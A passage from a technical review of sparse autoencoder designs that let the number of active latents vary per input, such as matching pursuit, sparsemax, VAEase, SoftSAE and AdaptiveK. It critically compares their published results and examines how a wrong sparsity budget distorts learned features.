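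Unexplained energy is a more serious problem. Suppose an activation in 2,304 dimensions contains 10 features of size 1 plus random noise with the energy of one more feature. The dictionary has 16,384 random directions, which the encoder uses as detectors. After the rule selects the 10 true latents, about one unit of energy is still unmatched. The strongest false latents have only about 0.05 units each, so the rule adds roughly 20 of them. An autoencoder that leaves a tenth or more of the variance unexplained would have this problem on most inputs.

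Matching pursuit instead measures the residual $r$, the part of the input not yet explained. Like orthogonal matching pursuit, it repeatedly adds the direction that best matches $r$, but it never refits the earlier coefficients. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) and *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) build this procedure into an autoencoder called MP-SAE.

Each step changes the squared error by a known amount:

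$$\lVert r_{t+1} \rVert_2^2 = \lVert r_t \rVert_2^2 - (d_j \cdot r_t)^2.$$

The error therefore never rises when the encoder takes more steps, whereas a TopK autoencoder gets worse if it keeps many more latents than it did in training. MP-SAE unrolls the procedure for a fixed number of steps, which sets the same maximum number of latents for every input. If it instead runs until the error is within a tolerance, the number of latents depends on the input. With a tolerance of 10% of the squared length, it chooses the same latents on inputs A and B as orthogonal matching pursuit did, including the wrong pair on input B. With a much smaller tolerance, and if negative coefficients are allowed, matching pursuit would also add $-0.72\,d_2$ and use three latents for two features.

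This kind of tolerance fixes the reconstruction quality instead of the number of active latents. For an input with 15% noise, the autoencoder would keep adding false latents until the error fell to 10%, as in Top-AFA.

The stronger argument for MP-SAE is about which latents it chooses. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* cites a result that matching pursuit can recover the active features even in a very coherent dictionary, as long as directions overlap only within small groups. This would cover close pairs such as "Christmas" and "December", which invalidate the ordinary coherence guarantee. *From Flat to Hierarchical* applies the method to features on several levels of generality, where a specific feature may overlap with others on its own level but hardly at all with those on the levels above. The algorithm guarantees only that the residual is orthogonal to the most recently chosen direction,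 but in the experiments the residual was often nearly orthogonal to all the earlier ones too.

Each step of matching pursuit compares the residual with the whole dictionary, so selecting 50 latents takes about 50 times as much computation as a single encoder pass, unless the implementation stores the overlaps between directions. Vompa's gain from matching pursuit on Qwen3-4B came from better selection rather than from varying the number of latents, because TopK had the same budget.

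### Scores that must add up to one

Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, get a variable count from the activation function itself. Their encoder works like an attention layer. It compares a linear transformation of the activation with a key vector for each latent, which gives a score $s_j$. A function called sparsemax turns the scores into coefficients:

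$$z_j = \max(s_j - \tau,\, 0), \qquad \text{with } \tau \text{ chosen so that } \sum_j z_j = 1.$$

The threshold $\tau$ is different for every input. Sorting the scores from largest to smallest shows how many latents stay active. The $r$-th is active if the combined lead of the higher scores over it is less than one:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{r} \big(s_{(i)} - s_{(r)}\big) < 1.$$

Many similar scores therefore give many active latents, and one dominant score gives only one. Wang and colleagues treat the number of active latents as a measure of the input's complexity. However, similar scores can also come from overlapping directions. If the scores are the pre-activations from the two-dimensional example, the second score on input A is 0.6 below the first and its latent stays active, so an input with one feature gets two active latents.

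The count also falls as the input's scale grows, whereas with a fixed threshold it would rise. Input A activates all three latents at half strength and only one at double strength. Training can't remove this effect, because the scores come from linear maps without biases, so they always grow in proportion to the activation.

Since the coefficients add up to one, the reconstruction is a weighted average of the decoder's vectors. Input A has the same reconstruction at twice its strength as at ten times its strength, because both give a coefficient of 1 for $d_3$ and 0 for the others. This differs from modeling an activation as a sum of features with independent strengths.

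The design still did well in image experiments. Wang and colleagues trained it on CLIP with 49,152 latents, and it used an average of 24 per sample on ImageNet. They then retrained TopK and BatchTopK with a budget of 24 instead of 32. The table gives CLIP's accuracy in recognising dishes in Food101, a collection of food photographs, when reconstructions replace its internal activations. The first accuracy column uses only the 10 latents that are active most often for each class.

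| Design | Active latents | Accuracy, top 10 latents | Accuracy, all latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 32 | 30.2% | 55.0% |
| TopK | 24 | 42.9% | 47.7% |
| BatchTopK | 32 on average | 49.0% | 75.4% |
| BatchTopK | 24 on average | 49.5% | 75.6% |
| Sparsemax | 24 on average | 59.2% | 80.0% |

The comparison at 24 is the fairest, and sparsemax does clearly better there. An ablation on ImageNet suggests that the activation function matters more than the attention architecture. With the top 10 latents, a ReLU autoencoder reached 22.2%. Adding only the attention architecture raised this to 24.1%, adding only sparsemax raised it to 39.7%, and adding both raised it to 42.1%. The ablation didn't include an attention-based autoencoder with TopK, so it can't separate the benefit of varying the number of active features from the benefit of replacing ReLU with a better activation function.

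The text results are harder to interpret. On GPT-2 small with 3,072 latents, sparsemax had a normalised error of 0.005, against 0.014 for TopK with $k = 32$. The error tables don't list how many latents were active, so sparsemax may have had a lower error only because it used more of them. The TopK error also changes erratically, from 0.014 to 0.059, 0.010 and 0.055, with each doubling of the dictionary size. A larger dictionary shouldn't quadruple the error, so something else presumably differed between the runs.

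### Switching latents off with noise

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, start from the variational autoencoder (VAE), in which the encoder gives every latent a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$. The decoder receives a random number drawn from that normal distribution. Training adds a penalty for each latent:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\right).$$

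The penalty is zero when $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$, which makes the latent pure noise. A latent that carries information needs a small $\sigma_j$. At $\sigma_j = 0.01$, its penalty is 4.1 plus $\mu_j^2/2$, whatever it represents. As long as the means are moderate, this works rather like an L0 penalty, which adds a fixed amount for each active latent.

An ordinary VAE has trouble changing which latents are active from one input to the next. Noise from an unused latent would spoil the reconstruction, so the decoder learns to ignore that latent on every input. Lu and colleagues' design, VAEase, multiplies each random value by $1 - \sigma_j$ before decoding, which turns pure noise into zero and leaves a precise value almost unchanged. The same latent can then be active on one input and inactive on another. The number of active latents depends on the penalty and the decoder's noise level,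 which is also learned during training.

VAEase can provably find the right number in an idealised case where the data lie on several surfaces, each with its own dimension. As the decoder's noise level goes to zero, the best solution reconstructs the data perfectly and uses as many active latents on each surface as the surface has dimensions. A sum of $S$ features with freely varying strengths lies in an $S$-dimensional subspace, so this result seems to guarantee that VAEase finds the true count.

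But the theorem requires the number of latents to be at least the sum of the surfaces' dimensions. Three features that occur in pairs form three two-dimensional planes, so the theorem requires six latents instead of three. With 16,384 features in combinations of 10, the required number is enormous. The theorem therefore doesn't cover cases where many combinations reuse the same features. It also describes the best possible solution, which training might not reach.

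In a synthetic test with three four-dimensional subspaces in 40 dimensions, VAEase used 5, 4 and 4 latents, while TopK used 10, 10 and 7. TopK's counts exceed its budget of 4 latents per point because it used different sets of four for different points in the same subspace, and the test averages the latents over each subspace before counting them. On four curved surfaces of dimension 5, 5, 10 and 10, VAEase used 5, 5, 11 and 11 latents, while TopK used 10, 12, 18 and 19.

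Lu and colleagues also trained each design on about 2.1 million activations from a Pythia model. VAEase had 12% less error than TopK (39.5 against 45.1) with 25% fewer active latents (an average of 22.5 against 30). This is a much larger gain than any design with a shared budget has shown. On text embeddings, the vectors that a language model outputs for whole passages, VAEase had an error of 0.187 with 16.7 active latents, and TopK had an error of 0.217 with 30.

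VAEase's counts of active latents call for some caution because its inactive latents are only close to zero, so the counts depend on a statistical cut-off. On images of clothing, masking the inactive latents left the error almost unchanged, which supports the counts there. The language model results also call for caution, since Lu and colleagues compared only errors and counts and did not study what the latents mean.

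### How SoftSAE compares with a fixed count

*SoftSAE* has the most detailed comparison on a language model, using layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B and dictionaries of 16,384 latents. The table shows the results for a target of 80 active latents. It includes the Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size and shares its budget of active latents across a batch.

| Design | Average active count | Variance explained | Absorption | Removal of unwanted concepts |
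| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 80.0 | 0.882 | 0.159 | 0.101 |
| BatchTopK | 75.6 | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.111 |
| SoftSAE | 74.4 | 0.874 | 0.093 | 0.100 |
| Matryoshka | 75.0 | 0.869 | 0.015 | 0.203 |

SoftSAE used fewer latents than TopK, but this explains only part of its lower score. Interpolating between the TopK results gives TopK a score of about 0.879 at 74.4 latents, still 0.005 higher than SoftSAE's. With the same adjustment, SoftSAE scores 0.002 to 0.012 lower than TopK at all five targets from 20 to 320. On CLIP, it also scores slightly lower at a target of 140.

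This result is surprising because SoftSAE learns its counts from the reconstruction error, so in principle it could predict the same count for every input and do as well as TopK. The switch from soft to hard selection may hurt performance more than the variable count helps it. Most of the training uses weights that the final autoencoder doesn't have, and only the last 10,000 steps can adapt the dictionary to the hard rule.

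SoftSAE's results on absorption look better. The absorption score measures how much of a concept's signal comes from latents other than the main ones for that concept, so lower is better. SoftSAE scored lower than both TopK and BatchTopK at every target from 40 upwards, but at 20 it scored 0.299 against 0.255 for TopK. Matryoshka scored far lower than SoftSAE at every target up to 160, and higher only at 320. Nested dictionaries seem to reduce absorption much more than a separate count for each input does.

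The last column comes from a test that removes the latents most associated with an unwanted concept, such as gender, and checks whether a classifier of professions then relies less on that concept. Higher scores are better. SoftSAE beat both TopK and BatchTopK at four of the five targets, all except 80. A related test checks whether removing the latents for one class leaves the classifiers for other classes intact. SoftSAE had the best score of the four designs on this test at a target of 320 (0.250) but the worst at 80. The table lists only one value per setting, so it is hard to tell how much of these differences is due to chance.

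SoftSAE also takes longer to train. On Gemma-2 2B it took about 6 hours, compared with 2.5 for the other designs, and on CLIP it took about 2 hours, compared with 1.5. The soft version of TopK accounts for most of the extra time and becomes a bottleneck at around 65,000 latents.

### How AdaptiveK compares with its baselines

Yao and colleagues report a much clearer advantage for AdaptiveK. They say that on eight language models it had a lower error than all seven competing designs, including TopK, BatchTopK, Gated and Matryoshka, at the same average number of active features. In their results, it also explained more variance and had higher cosine similarity.

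The baselines trained on the same data as AdaptiveK, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But 250,000 activations is very little data. In batches of 2,048, it provides about 122 training steps, and the joint phase is roughly the last 12. There are only 15 activations for each of the 16,384 latents, and a feature that occurs on one token in 100,000 would appear two or three times. SAEBench's autoencoders trained on 500 million tokens, 2,000 times as many.

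The results look like those of undertrained autoencoders. AdaptiveK explained 0.743 of the variance on Gemma-2 2B with an average of 214 latents, although another table in the paper gives 0.80 for what seems to be the same setting. In the SoftSAE experiments, a TopK autoencoder of the same size reached 0.828 with only 20 latents. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the activations differ, but the gap is large.

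The paper's tests of the steepness $s$ also provide little evidence that the variable count helps. A steeper curve makes the budgets vary more between texts.

| Steepness $s$ | Range of budgets | Average count | Variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 143 to 225 | 188 | 0.738 |
| 6 | 96 to 291 | 214 | 0.743 |
| 12 | 58 to 315 | 232 | 0.742 |

Raising the steepness from 2 to 12 adds 44 latents on average. When Yao and colleagues raised $k_{\max}$ from 320 to 480, the average count rose from 214 to 313 and variance explained rose from 0.743 to 0.768, which is about 0.0025 for every 10 latents. At that rate, the extra 44 latents should have added 0.011 to variance explained, but they added 0.004. Spreading the budget more widely therefore didn't help and may have hurt slightly. The test isn't conclusive, because these differences are small and even the flattest curve doesn't give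 every input the same budget.

AdaptiveK scored well on most measures of feature quality. One test measures how well an autoencoder can be used to change a single fact in the language model, such as the country that Paris is in, without changing related facts. AdaptiveK scored 0.62, far above TopK and Matryoshka at similar counts. It also had better absorption scores than SAEBench's autoencoders, which were trained on much more data. That result is less impressive given AdaptiveK's high count, because absorption in TopK falls steeply as the count rises, from 0.255 at a target of 20 to 0.048 at 320 in the SoftSAE experiments. An autoencoder trained on few examples may also have learned fewer of the specific latents that cause absorption.

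AdaptiveK is trained on last tokens, so it may not work on other tokens. Yao and colleagues tested it on Gemma-2 9B at six positions.

| Token position | Budget | Variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 267 | 0.787 |
| 100 | 282 | 0.826 |
| 200 | 285 | 0.827 |
| 500 | 285 | 0.820 |
| 800 | 286 | 0.833 |
| 1,000 | 290 | 0.815 |

The paper describes the quality as stable, which is true from position 100 onwards, but the unexplained share is 21% at position 10, compared with 17% at position 800. The test has no baselines, so it shows that AdaptiveK still works at other positions but not that it works better than TopK there. Averages by position also can't show whether the budget changes sensibly from one token to the next within a text.

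The reported training times are puzzling too. One run took 7.7 days for AdaptiveK and 9.6 to 9.7 days for each of the seven other designs. An autoencoder shouldn't need days for 122 steps, so nearly all of this time probably went into running the language model on the texts. Yao and colleagues add that covering six sparsity levels with another design would take over six times as long as one AdaptiveK run. But one AdaptiveK run gives only one average count of active features, so it doesn't replace those six runs.

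### Why the two comparisons disagree

Both papers compare their methods with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka on Gemma-2 2B with 16,384 latents. AdaptiveK reconstructs better than all three, but SoftSAE reconstructs worse than TopK and BatchTopK. If varying the number of active features greatly improved reconstruction, the improvement should be clearer in SoftSAE, because its counts come from the reconstruction error, while AdaptiveK's come from ratings of the text.

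The most obvious difference is the length of training. SoftSAE's comparison ran for about 146,000 steps, while AdaptiveK's ran for 122. After so few steps, the ranking of the designs may depend mostly on how fast each one learns at the start. Yao and colleagues gave AdaptiveK a warm-up of 15 steps, during which weight updates gradually get larger. Their baselines used a public code library. If the baselines kept a warm-up meant for long training, such as the 1,000 steps in the SoftSAE experiments, their training would have ended before the warm-up did. That would give AdaptiveK a large advantage unrelated to the number of active features, but this is only a guess because the paper's main text doesn't give the baselines' warm-up.

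AdaptiveK also used different activations, taken from one token in each text, always at the end of a long context. Complexity averaged over a long passage may be a better guide to the number of features at such a token than at an arbitrary one. AdaptiveK's loss also includes an L1 penalty, which TopK normally lacks.

Training a control with AdaptiveK's procedure but with $k$ fixed at 214 for every input would distinguish between these explanations. The steepness results suggest that the control would reconstruct about as well as AdaptiveK.

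## Whether the number of active features follows complexity

AdaptiveK and SoftSAE are based on the claims that inputs differ in how many features they need and that complex inputs need more. *SoftSAE* gives a conjunction in a text and a uniform background in an image as examples of inputs that need few features, and specialised terminology and cluttered scenes as examples of inputs that need many. This sounds plausible, but the number of features, the number of active latents and the complexity of an input can each change without the others.

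### Four quantities that can come apart

The true count is the number of features the network combines in an activation. The measured active count is the number of latents a particular autoencoder uses for that activation. Rated complexity is the score a person or language model gives the text or image.

The fourth quantity is intrinsic dimension, which *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) defines as the smallest number of dimensions that can describe the data with minimal loss of information. A local estimate uses only an activation's near neighbours to measure how many independent ways the activation can vary. *SoftSAE* gives differences in local dimension as its theoretical reason for varying the number of active features.

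Suppose three features have orthogonal directions of length one, and their strengths depend on the time of year $t$:

$$a_j(t) = 2 + \cos\!\left(t + \tfrac{2\pi j}{3}\right), \qquad j = 1, 2, 3.$$

Each strength stays between 1 and 3, so all three features are always active and the true count is 3. But the activation depends only on $t$, so the activations form a closed curve, which has dimension 1. The dimension would be 3 if the strengths varied independently and 0 if they never changed, but the true count would still be 3 in both cases.

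The measured count depends on the dictionary. An autoencoder that has learned the three true directions uses three latents and reconstructs every activation exactly. Another might have 12 latents pointing at evenly spaced positions on the curve, roughly one for each month. This autoencoder can use only the nearest latent and leave less than 0.8% of the squared length unexplained. Rated complexity may not change, since a sentence about March is no harder to read than one about August.

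The unchanging marker that opens each text is a real example of this. Its dimension is zero, but we can't infer from that how many features the network stores there.

An estimate of dimension can also be much larger than the true number of active features. If an activation has 500 neighbours that each contain one feature, and all of these features are different, the true number is 1 for each neighbour but the neighbourhood spans 500 dimensions. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) estimates a dimension of 569 for the token "But", whose nearest neighbours include "Yet", "However" and "nevertheless". Conjunctions like "But" are supposed to need very few features. The estimate is for the vector that the model stores for the token before reading any context, so "But" in a sentence may still have few features. However, the estimate suggests that a word's apparent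 simplicity is a poor guide to its dimension.

Estimates of a dataset's dimension vary widely. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Lu and colleagues cite published values from 10 to over 100. To get data with a known limit, they trained an image generator on MNIST that takes 16 random numbers as input, so its images can have at most 16 dimensions. On these images, two estimators based on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, gave 106 and 170. Their own method, VAEase, used an average of 14.9 active latents. *SoftSAE* cites LIDL, one of the methods that produced the published MNIST values, as evidence that dimension varies across natural data.

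### How much the count varies between tokens

In BatchTopK autoencoders, the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. Ayonrinde's *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* plots the distribution for GPT-2 small, and it has two peaks. Most tokens are close to the main peak, and the opening marker accounts for the lower one, at about 10 latents.

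The marker alone can make the spread look large. Suppose that an average of 49 latents are active per token, about 0.8% of 6,144, and that every 64-token text opens with a marker that activates 10. The other tokens then average 49.6. Even if they all had the same count, the standard deviation over all tokens would be about 5, compared with 7 for independent rare features with a mean of 49. A range from one to 80 therefore shows little about ordinary tokens unless the markers are left out.

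Gao and colleagues' autoencoders reconstructed later tokens less well, but AdaptiveK did worst at position 10. AdaptiveK used 19 more latents at position 800 than at position 10, which should explain only about a tenth of the difference in reconstruction. It had trained only on tokens at the end of long texts, so tokens at position 10 were probably unlike its training data. A token can therefore be hard to reconstruct because the training data contained few like it, regardless of how many features are truly active.

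Intrinsic dimension also changes from layer to layer, while a text has only one complexity rating. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) finds that the dimension peaks in a distinct group of layers. The peak is much smaller for random text and doesn't appear in untrained models. Random text is hard to read and to predict, so in this case difficulty and dimension move in opposite directions.

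These dimensions describe whole collections of inputs, but a design that sets a count for each token needs local dimensions. *Bridging the Dimensional Chasm* (2025) argues that most analyses look at prompts, for instance through their final token, and overlook the tokens within them. *Less is More* (2025) comes closer, since it uses a neighbourhood around each token's vector in context.

The type of token also seems to matter, and ratings would miss this. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares latents tied to single tokens in two families of autoencoders for Gemma-2 2B: BatchTopK and Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders. Over 474 matched pairs, the families agreed about causal importance for 93% of code and maths tokens but only 29% of function words, such as "the" and "of". The paper's explanation is that function words are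 frequent enough for several latents to share their representation, while a token such as "operatorname" occupies a narrow region. If so, a technical token in a difficult text could need fewer latents than "of". This is only a hint, because the study did not measure the number of active latents.

### AdaptiveK's complexity ratings

Yao and colleagues provide the most detailed data on rated complexity. They had GPT-4.1-mini give each text six scores, using a checklist for each score. The vocabulary score, for example, covers word length and the share of words outside the 5,000 most frequent, and the syntax score covers sentence length and passive voice. They then trained three kinds of predictor on activations from Pythia-70M, using 250,000 texts for training and 10,000 for testing.

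| Predictor | Error (RMSE, in points) | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | 1.41 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Small neural network | 1.37 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Boosted decision trees | 1.42 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The linear probe does about as well as the more flexible predictors, which supports the claim that activations encode the ratings roughly linearly. With a Pearson correlation of 0.72, the probe accounts for about half of the variance in the ratings. The correlation and the error together imply that the ratings have a standard deviation of about 2 points.

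On Gemma-2 2B, the correlation rises from 0.77 at layer 4 to 0.81 at layer 22. A probe restricted to the 200 directions in which activations vary most still reaches 0.72, against 0.79 for the full probe. Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe hasn't just memorised its training texts. Memorisation was already unlikely, because there were over 100 training texts for each of the probe's weights and a separate test set. Genre is a more serious concern because the texts mix literature, academic papers and web pages. A probe could predict high ratings by detecting physics papers, without measuring anything else about complexity.

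Unlike the results above, Yao and colleagues' plot of the budget against the complexity rating concerns the number of features. They find a roughly linear relation and conclude that complex texts "correctly receive larger k values". But AdaptiveK's formula assigns a larger budget whenever the probe's prediction is higher, so this relation would appear even if complex texts did not need more features. If the probe had predicted the share of passive sentences, the budget would have risen with that share instead.

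Six example texts show how closely the counts follow the formula.

| Rating | Probe's prediction | Budget | Active latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 3.18 | 95 | 95 |
| 3.5 | 4.26 | 137 | 137 |
| 5.2 | 5.39 | 187 | 187 |
| 6.2 | 6.05 | 216 | 216 |
| 9.1 | 9.19 | 298 | 242 |
| 9.6 | 8.91 | 294 | 294 |

The first text would have received 48 latents if the probe had predicted its rating exactly. The formula set every count except the one for the text on particle physics. That text had a budget of 298 latents but only 242 positive pre-activations, while the text rated 9.6 used its full budget of 294. Two texts are very little evidence, but they show that similar ratings can go with quite different counts.

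The rating and the budget also apply to different things. GPT-4.1-mini rates a passage of a thousand tokens or more, while the budget applies to the activation at the last token, which can be a word like "of" even in a dense passage of physics.

### SoftSAE's images and sentences

SoftSAE learns its counts from the reconstruction error without any ratings, so a link between count and complexity would be more meaningful than if it had been trained on ratings. *SoftSAE* shows the ImageNet photographs with the highest and lowest predicted counts. Most of the photographs with the highest counts contain written text or several objects, while most of those with the lowest contain a single object, often a bird, on a plain background. The paper also reports that the count for a sentence rises with the context and knowledge a reader needs to understand it.

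Examples from the two ends of a ranking can look convincing even when the overall relation is weak. Suppose predicted count and complexity both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3. The 0.1% of images with the highest counts would still average about one standard deviation above the mean in complexity, and the 0.1% with the lowest counts about one below. Yet the count would account for only 9% of the variance in complexity. A better test would be to have people who haven't seen the counts rate the complexity of randomly chosen images.

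The paper suggests that a few latents are enough for pictures of birds because CLIP separates the concept of a bird from others especially well. If so, the number of active latents depends on how CLIP and the dictionary represent birds as well as on how much the picture contains.

The learned count also depends on the target. When the target rose from 60 to 260, the average count on the same kind of images rose from 62.6 to 268.3. An image therefore has no single learned count, although its rank among other images could still be informative.

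The paper's masking test removes some of the content from images with high predicted counts. Covering parts of an image with black rectangles lowered the count, which supports the idea that the count depends on content. But blurring, cropping and filling the area with matching background lowered it more. In images that already had dark borders, extending the border inwards lowered the count more reliably than placing a rectangle over a detailed area. The paper concludes that the predictor partly treats sharp artificial edges as information.

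However, the predictor receives only CLIP's embedding, not the pixels, so the edges can affect it only through what CLIP represents. CLIP may represent a black rectangle as an object, in which case a higher count would be correct. Alternatively, masked photographs may be so unlike the training images that the dictionary needs more latents to approximate them. Predicted counts alone can't distinguish these explanations. Measuring each masked image's error at several budgets would show how many latents it needs.

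### Why the count depends on the autoencoder

A larger dictionary can use fewer latents for the same activation, as the 12 latents on the seasonal curve did. According to the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4, a dictionary of about a million latents leaves 36% of the variance unexplained with 32 active, while a dictionary of 131,072 needs about 88 active to reach the same error. The true number of active features is the same in both cases because the activations are the same.

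One reason is that latents in larger dictionaries are more specialised. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) fed single tokens to GPT-2 and found that each latent responded strongly to fewer of them as the dictionary grew. The SAE can then represent a common combination of features with one latent, but still needs several for a rare combination. Familiar inputs would therefore activate fewer latents than unfamiliar ones, even if both contained the same number of features.

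The threshold matters just as much. Take one input with 10 orthogonal features and another with 50, and let the $j$-th strongest feature on each have strength $1/j$. An encoder that keeps every feature at or above its threshold gives these counts:

| Threshold | Input with 10 features | Input with 50 features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 50 |

The same two inputs can therefore seem equally complex or differ by a factor of five.

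The training penalty also affects how many latents an autoencoder uses. Lu and colleagues generated four curved surfaces, with dimensions 5, 5, 10 and 10. An autoencoder with an L1 penalty used 20, 26, 39 and 29 latents on them, respectively, and one with a logarithmic penalty used 15, 28, 39 and 31. With the logarithmic penalty, one surface of dimension 5 used nearly as many latents as one of dimension 10 (28 and 31). These totals cover a whole surface, and a single point may use fewer.

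### A test without the circularity

A fair test would measure how many latents each input needs before anyone looks at its complexity. It could work as follows:

1. Train one dictionary that works at many budgets, such as HierarchicalTopK, without ratings or learned counts. For each new token, record how the error falls as the encoder adds latents one at a time.
2. Ask people or a language model to rate the text around each token without seeing these errors.
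3. Compare three ways of dividing the same total budget: equally, in line with the ratings, and with the rating-based budgets shuffled at random among the tokens.

If complex inputs need more latents, the rating-based budgets should give the lowest error and the shuffled budgets the highest. If the ratings are irrelevant, the rating-based and shuffled budgets should give the same error. For example, suppose half the inputs have 10 orthogonal features and half have 50, with the $j$-th feature at strength $1/\sqrt{j}$. Budgets of 10 and 50 that match the inputs lose nothing, a budget of 30 for every input loses 7% of the energy, and shuffling the budgets of 10 and 50 across inputs loses 11%.

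The comparison should exclude beginning-of-sequence tokens and control for token frequency, position and activation norm. Comparing the same word in simple and complex passages would remove most of the effect of frequency. Repeating the test with several dictionary sizes would show whether the same inputs activate more latents at every size. Repeating it with a dictionary trained on a budget shared across tokens would also help, in case training with an equal budget for each token evens out the counts.

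One control would be to train AdaptiveK again with a probe that points in a random direction, scaled to give the same spread of budgets. If that version reconstructed activations equally well, the complexity ratings would have contributed nothing to the result. Shuffling the budgets of an already trained AdaptiveK autoencoder would be a quicker but less fair test, because its dictionary has adapted to the original budgets.

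## What a wrong average does to the learned features

Even when the number of active latents can vary, the researcher still sets its average through a budget or a penalty. Papers usually treat this average as a trade-off, since fewer active latents are easier to interpret but more give better reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that the average has a correct value, and that an autoencoder trained at any other value learns the wrong directions.

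### Fifty features and three budgets

Their main synthetic dataset has 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions. The most common feature is active on about a third of inputs and the rarest on 5%, and random correlations make some features tend to occur together and others tend to avoid each other. The true count is 11 on average. (The probabilities given in the paper add up to 9.9, so one of its figures is probably slightly off.)

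In one experiment, BatchTopK autoencoders, which fix only the average number of active latents per input, were trained with averages of 5, 11 and 18. At 11, the autoencoder learned all the true directions. At 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for common features were the worst. At 18, many latents were still correct, and the rest mixed several features.

Next, they built an autoencoder from the 50 true directions and gave it a budget of 5. Its mean squared error over 100,000 samples was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained autoencoder with the same budget. Training uses only this error, and by that measure the trained autoencoder's wrong dictionary is better than the true one.

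A budget of 18 creates no such pressure, because the correct dictionary already reconstructs every input exactly and no other dictionary can have a lower error. But with about seven spare latents per input, other dictionaries can probably do nearly as well, so minimizing the loss does little to select the correct one.

### How mixing lowers the error

A smaller dataset with five orthogonal features shows which features get mixed. Each feature is active on 40% of inputs, so an average of 2 are active per input. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an autoencoder at the correct solution and trained it with an average of 1.8 active latents per input. The latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up a component of feature 0 but none of one another. When the correlation was −0.4 instead, the component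 of feature 0 was negative, and when there was no correlation, the latents stayed correct.

The mixing grew as the budget fell from 2.0 to 1.7. Below 1.7, the latents barely resembled the true features.

Negative mixing could affect many latents in a language model, because most pairs of specific topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

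Their first theorem explains the incentive with two features. Suppose feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40%, both with strength 1, and only one latent may be active. If the latent for feature 1 has the correct direction, it misses feature 2 whenever both are present, and the average error is 0.4. If its direction combines the two features in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4, the error is 0.31 on the first kind of input and 0.08 on the second, for an average of 0.15. A dictionary with one latent for feature 1 and another for the sum of the two features would have an error of zero.

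A second theorem covers any number of orthogonal features and applies TopK to each input. Tilt the direction of latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$:

$$d_i = \frac{g_i + \varepsilon g_j}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2}}.$$

On an input where TopK keeps latent $i$ but leaves out feature $j$, the squared error from these two features becomes

$$\frac{(a_j - \varepsilon a_i)^2}{1 + \varepsilon^2},$$

which initially falls at a rate of $2a_i a_j$. On inputs where feature $j$ is absent or has its own active latent, the tilt adds error, but only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. A small enough tilt therefore always helps, so the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum.

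For example, suppose TopK leaves out feature $j$ on 10% of the inputs where latent $i$ is active, feature $j$ is absent from the other 90%, and both features have strength 1. The best tilt is $\varepsilon = 0.11$, which lowers the average error on these inputs from 0.100 to 0.089.

The theorem doesn't fully match the experiments. Feature strengths are positive, so the formula always favours a positive tilt, even between features that are independent or negatively correlated. The paper says that correlation determines the sign, but its proof doesn't show this. The mismatch probably arises because the theorem assumes an autoencoder without biases, whereas the trained ones have them.

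### What the decoder bias absorbs

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) had already examined a closely related problem, in which a feature has no latent at all because the dictionary is too narrow. In feature hedging, a latent that should represent one feature also takes on part of the missing feature.

Their simplest test has two orthogonal features of strength 1 and an autoencoder with a single latent. When the features were independent, the latent learned feature 1 correctly, and the decoder bias contained feature 2 at a size of 0.2, exactly the probability that feature 2 is present. The bias adds the same vector to every reconstruction, so it can supply the average amount of a feature that has no latent. The latent can improve on this only if feature 2 is more or less common than usual when feature 1 is present.

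| Relation between the features | Chance of feature 2 when feature 1 is present | Chance of feature 2 when feature 1 is absent | What the latent learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | Feature 1 only |
| Feature 2 requires feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | Feature 1 plus about a quarter as much of feature 2 |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

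The mixing has the same sign as the difference between the two probabilities. A strong L1 penalty removed the mixing in the case of positive correlation, where mixing makes the latent active on more inputs. The penalty didn't help in the second and fourth cases, where mixing doesn't make the latent active more often.

To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, continued training, and measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones. They subtracted the movement along random directions and compared the result with an autoencoder that trained for equally long without the extra latents. In one case, they added a single latent, which came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most in that direction responded to "rel", an attribute of such links.

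Hedging on Gemma-2 2B was much stronger in narrow dictionaries, but it was still present at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested. Varying the average active count between 5 and 200 had only a minor effect, which seems to conflict with *Sparse but Wrong*. However, the measure detects features that had no latent before, so it could easily miss mixing among features that already have latents but can't use them.

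Matryoshka autoencoders had the lowest absorption scores in most of the *SoftSAE* comparisons, but the narrow inner dictionaries that reduce absorption also increase hedging.

### Starting too high or too low

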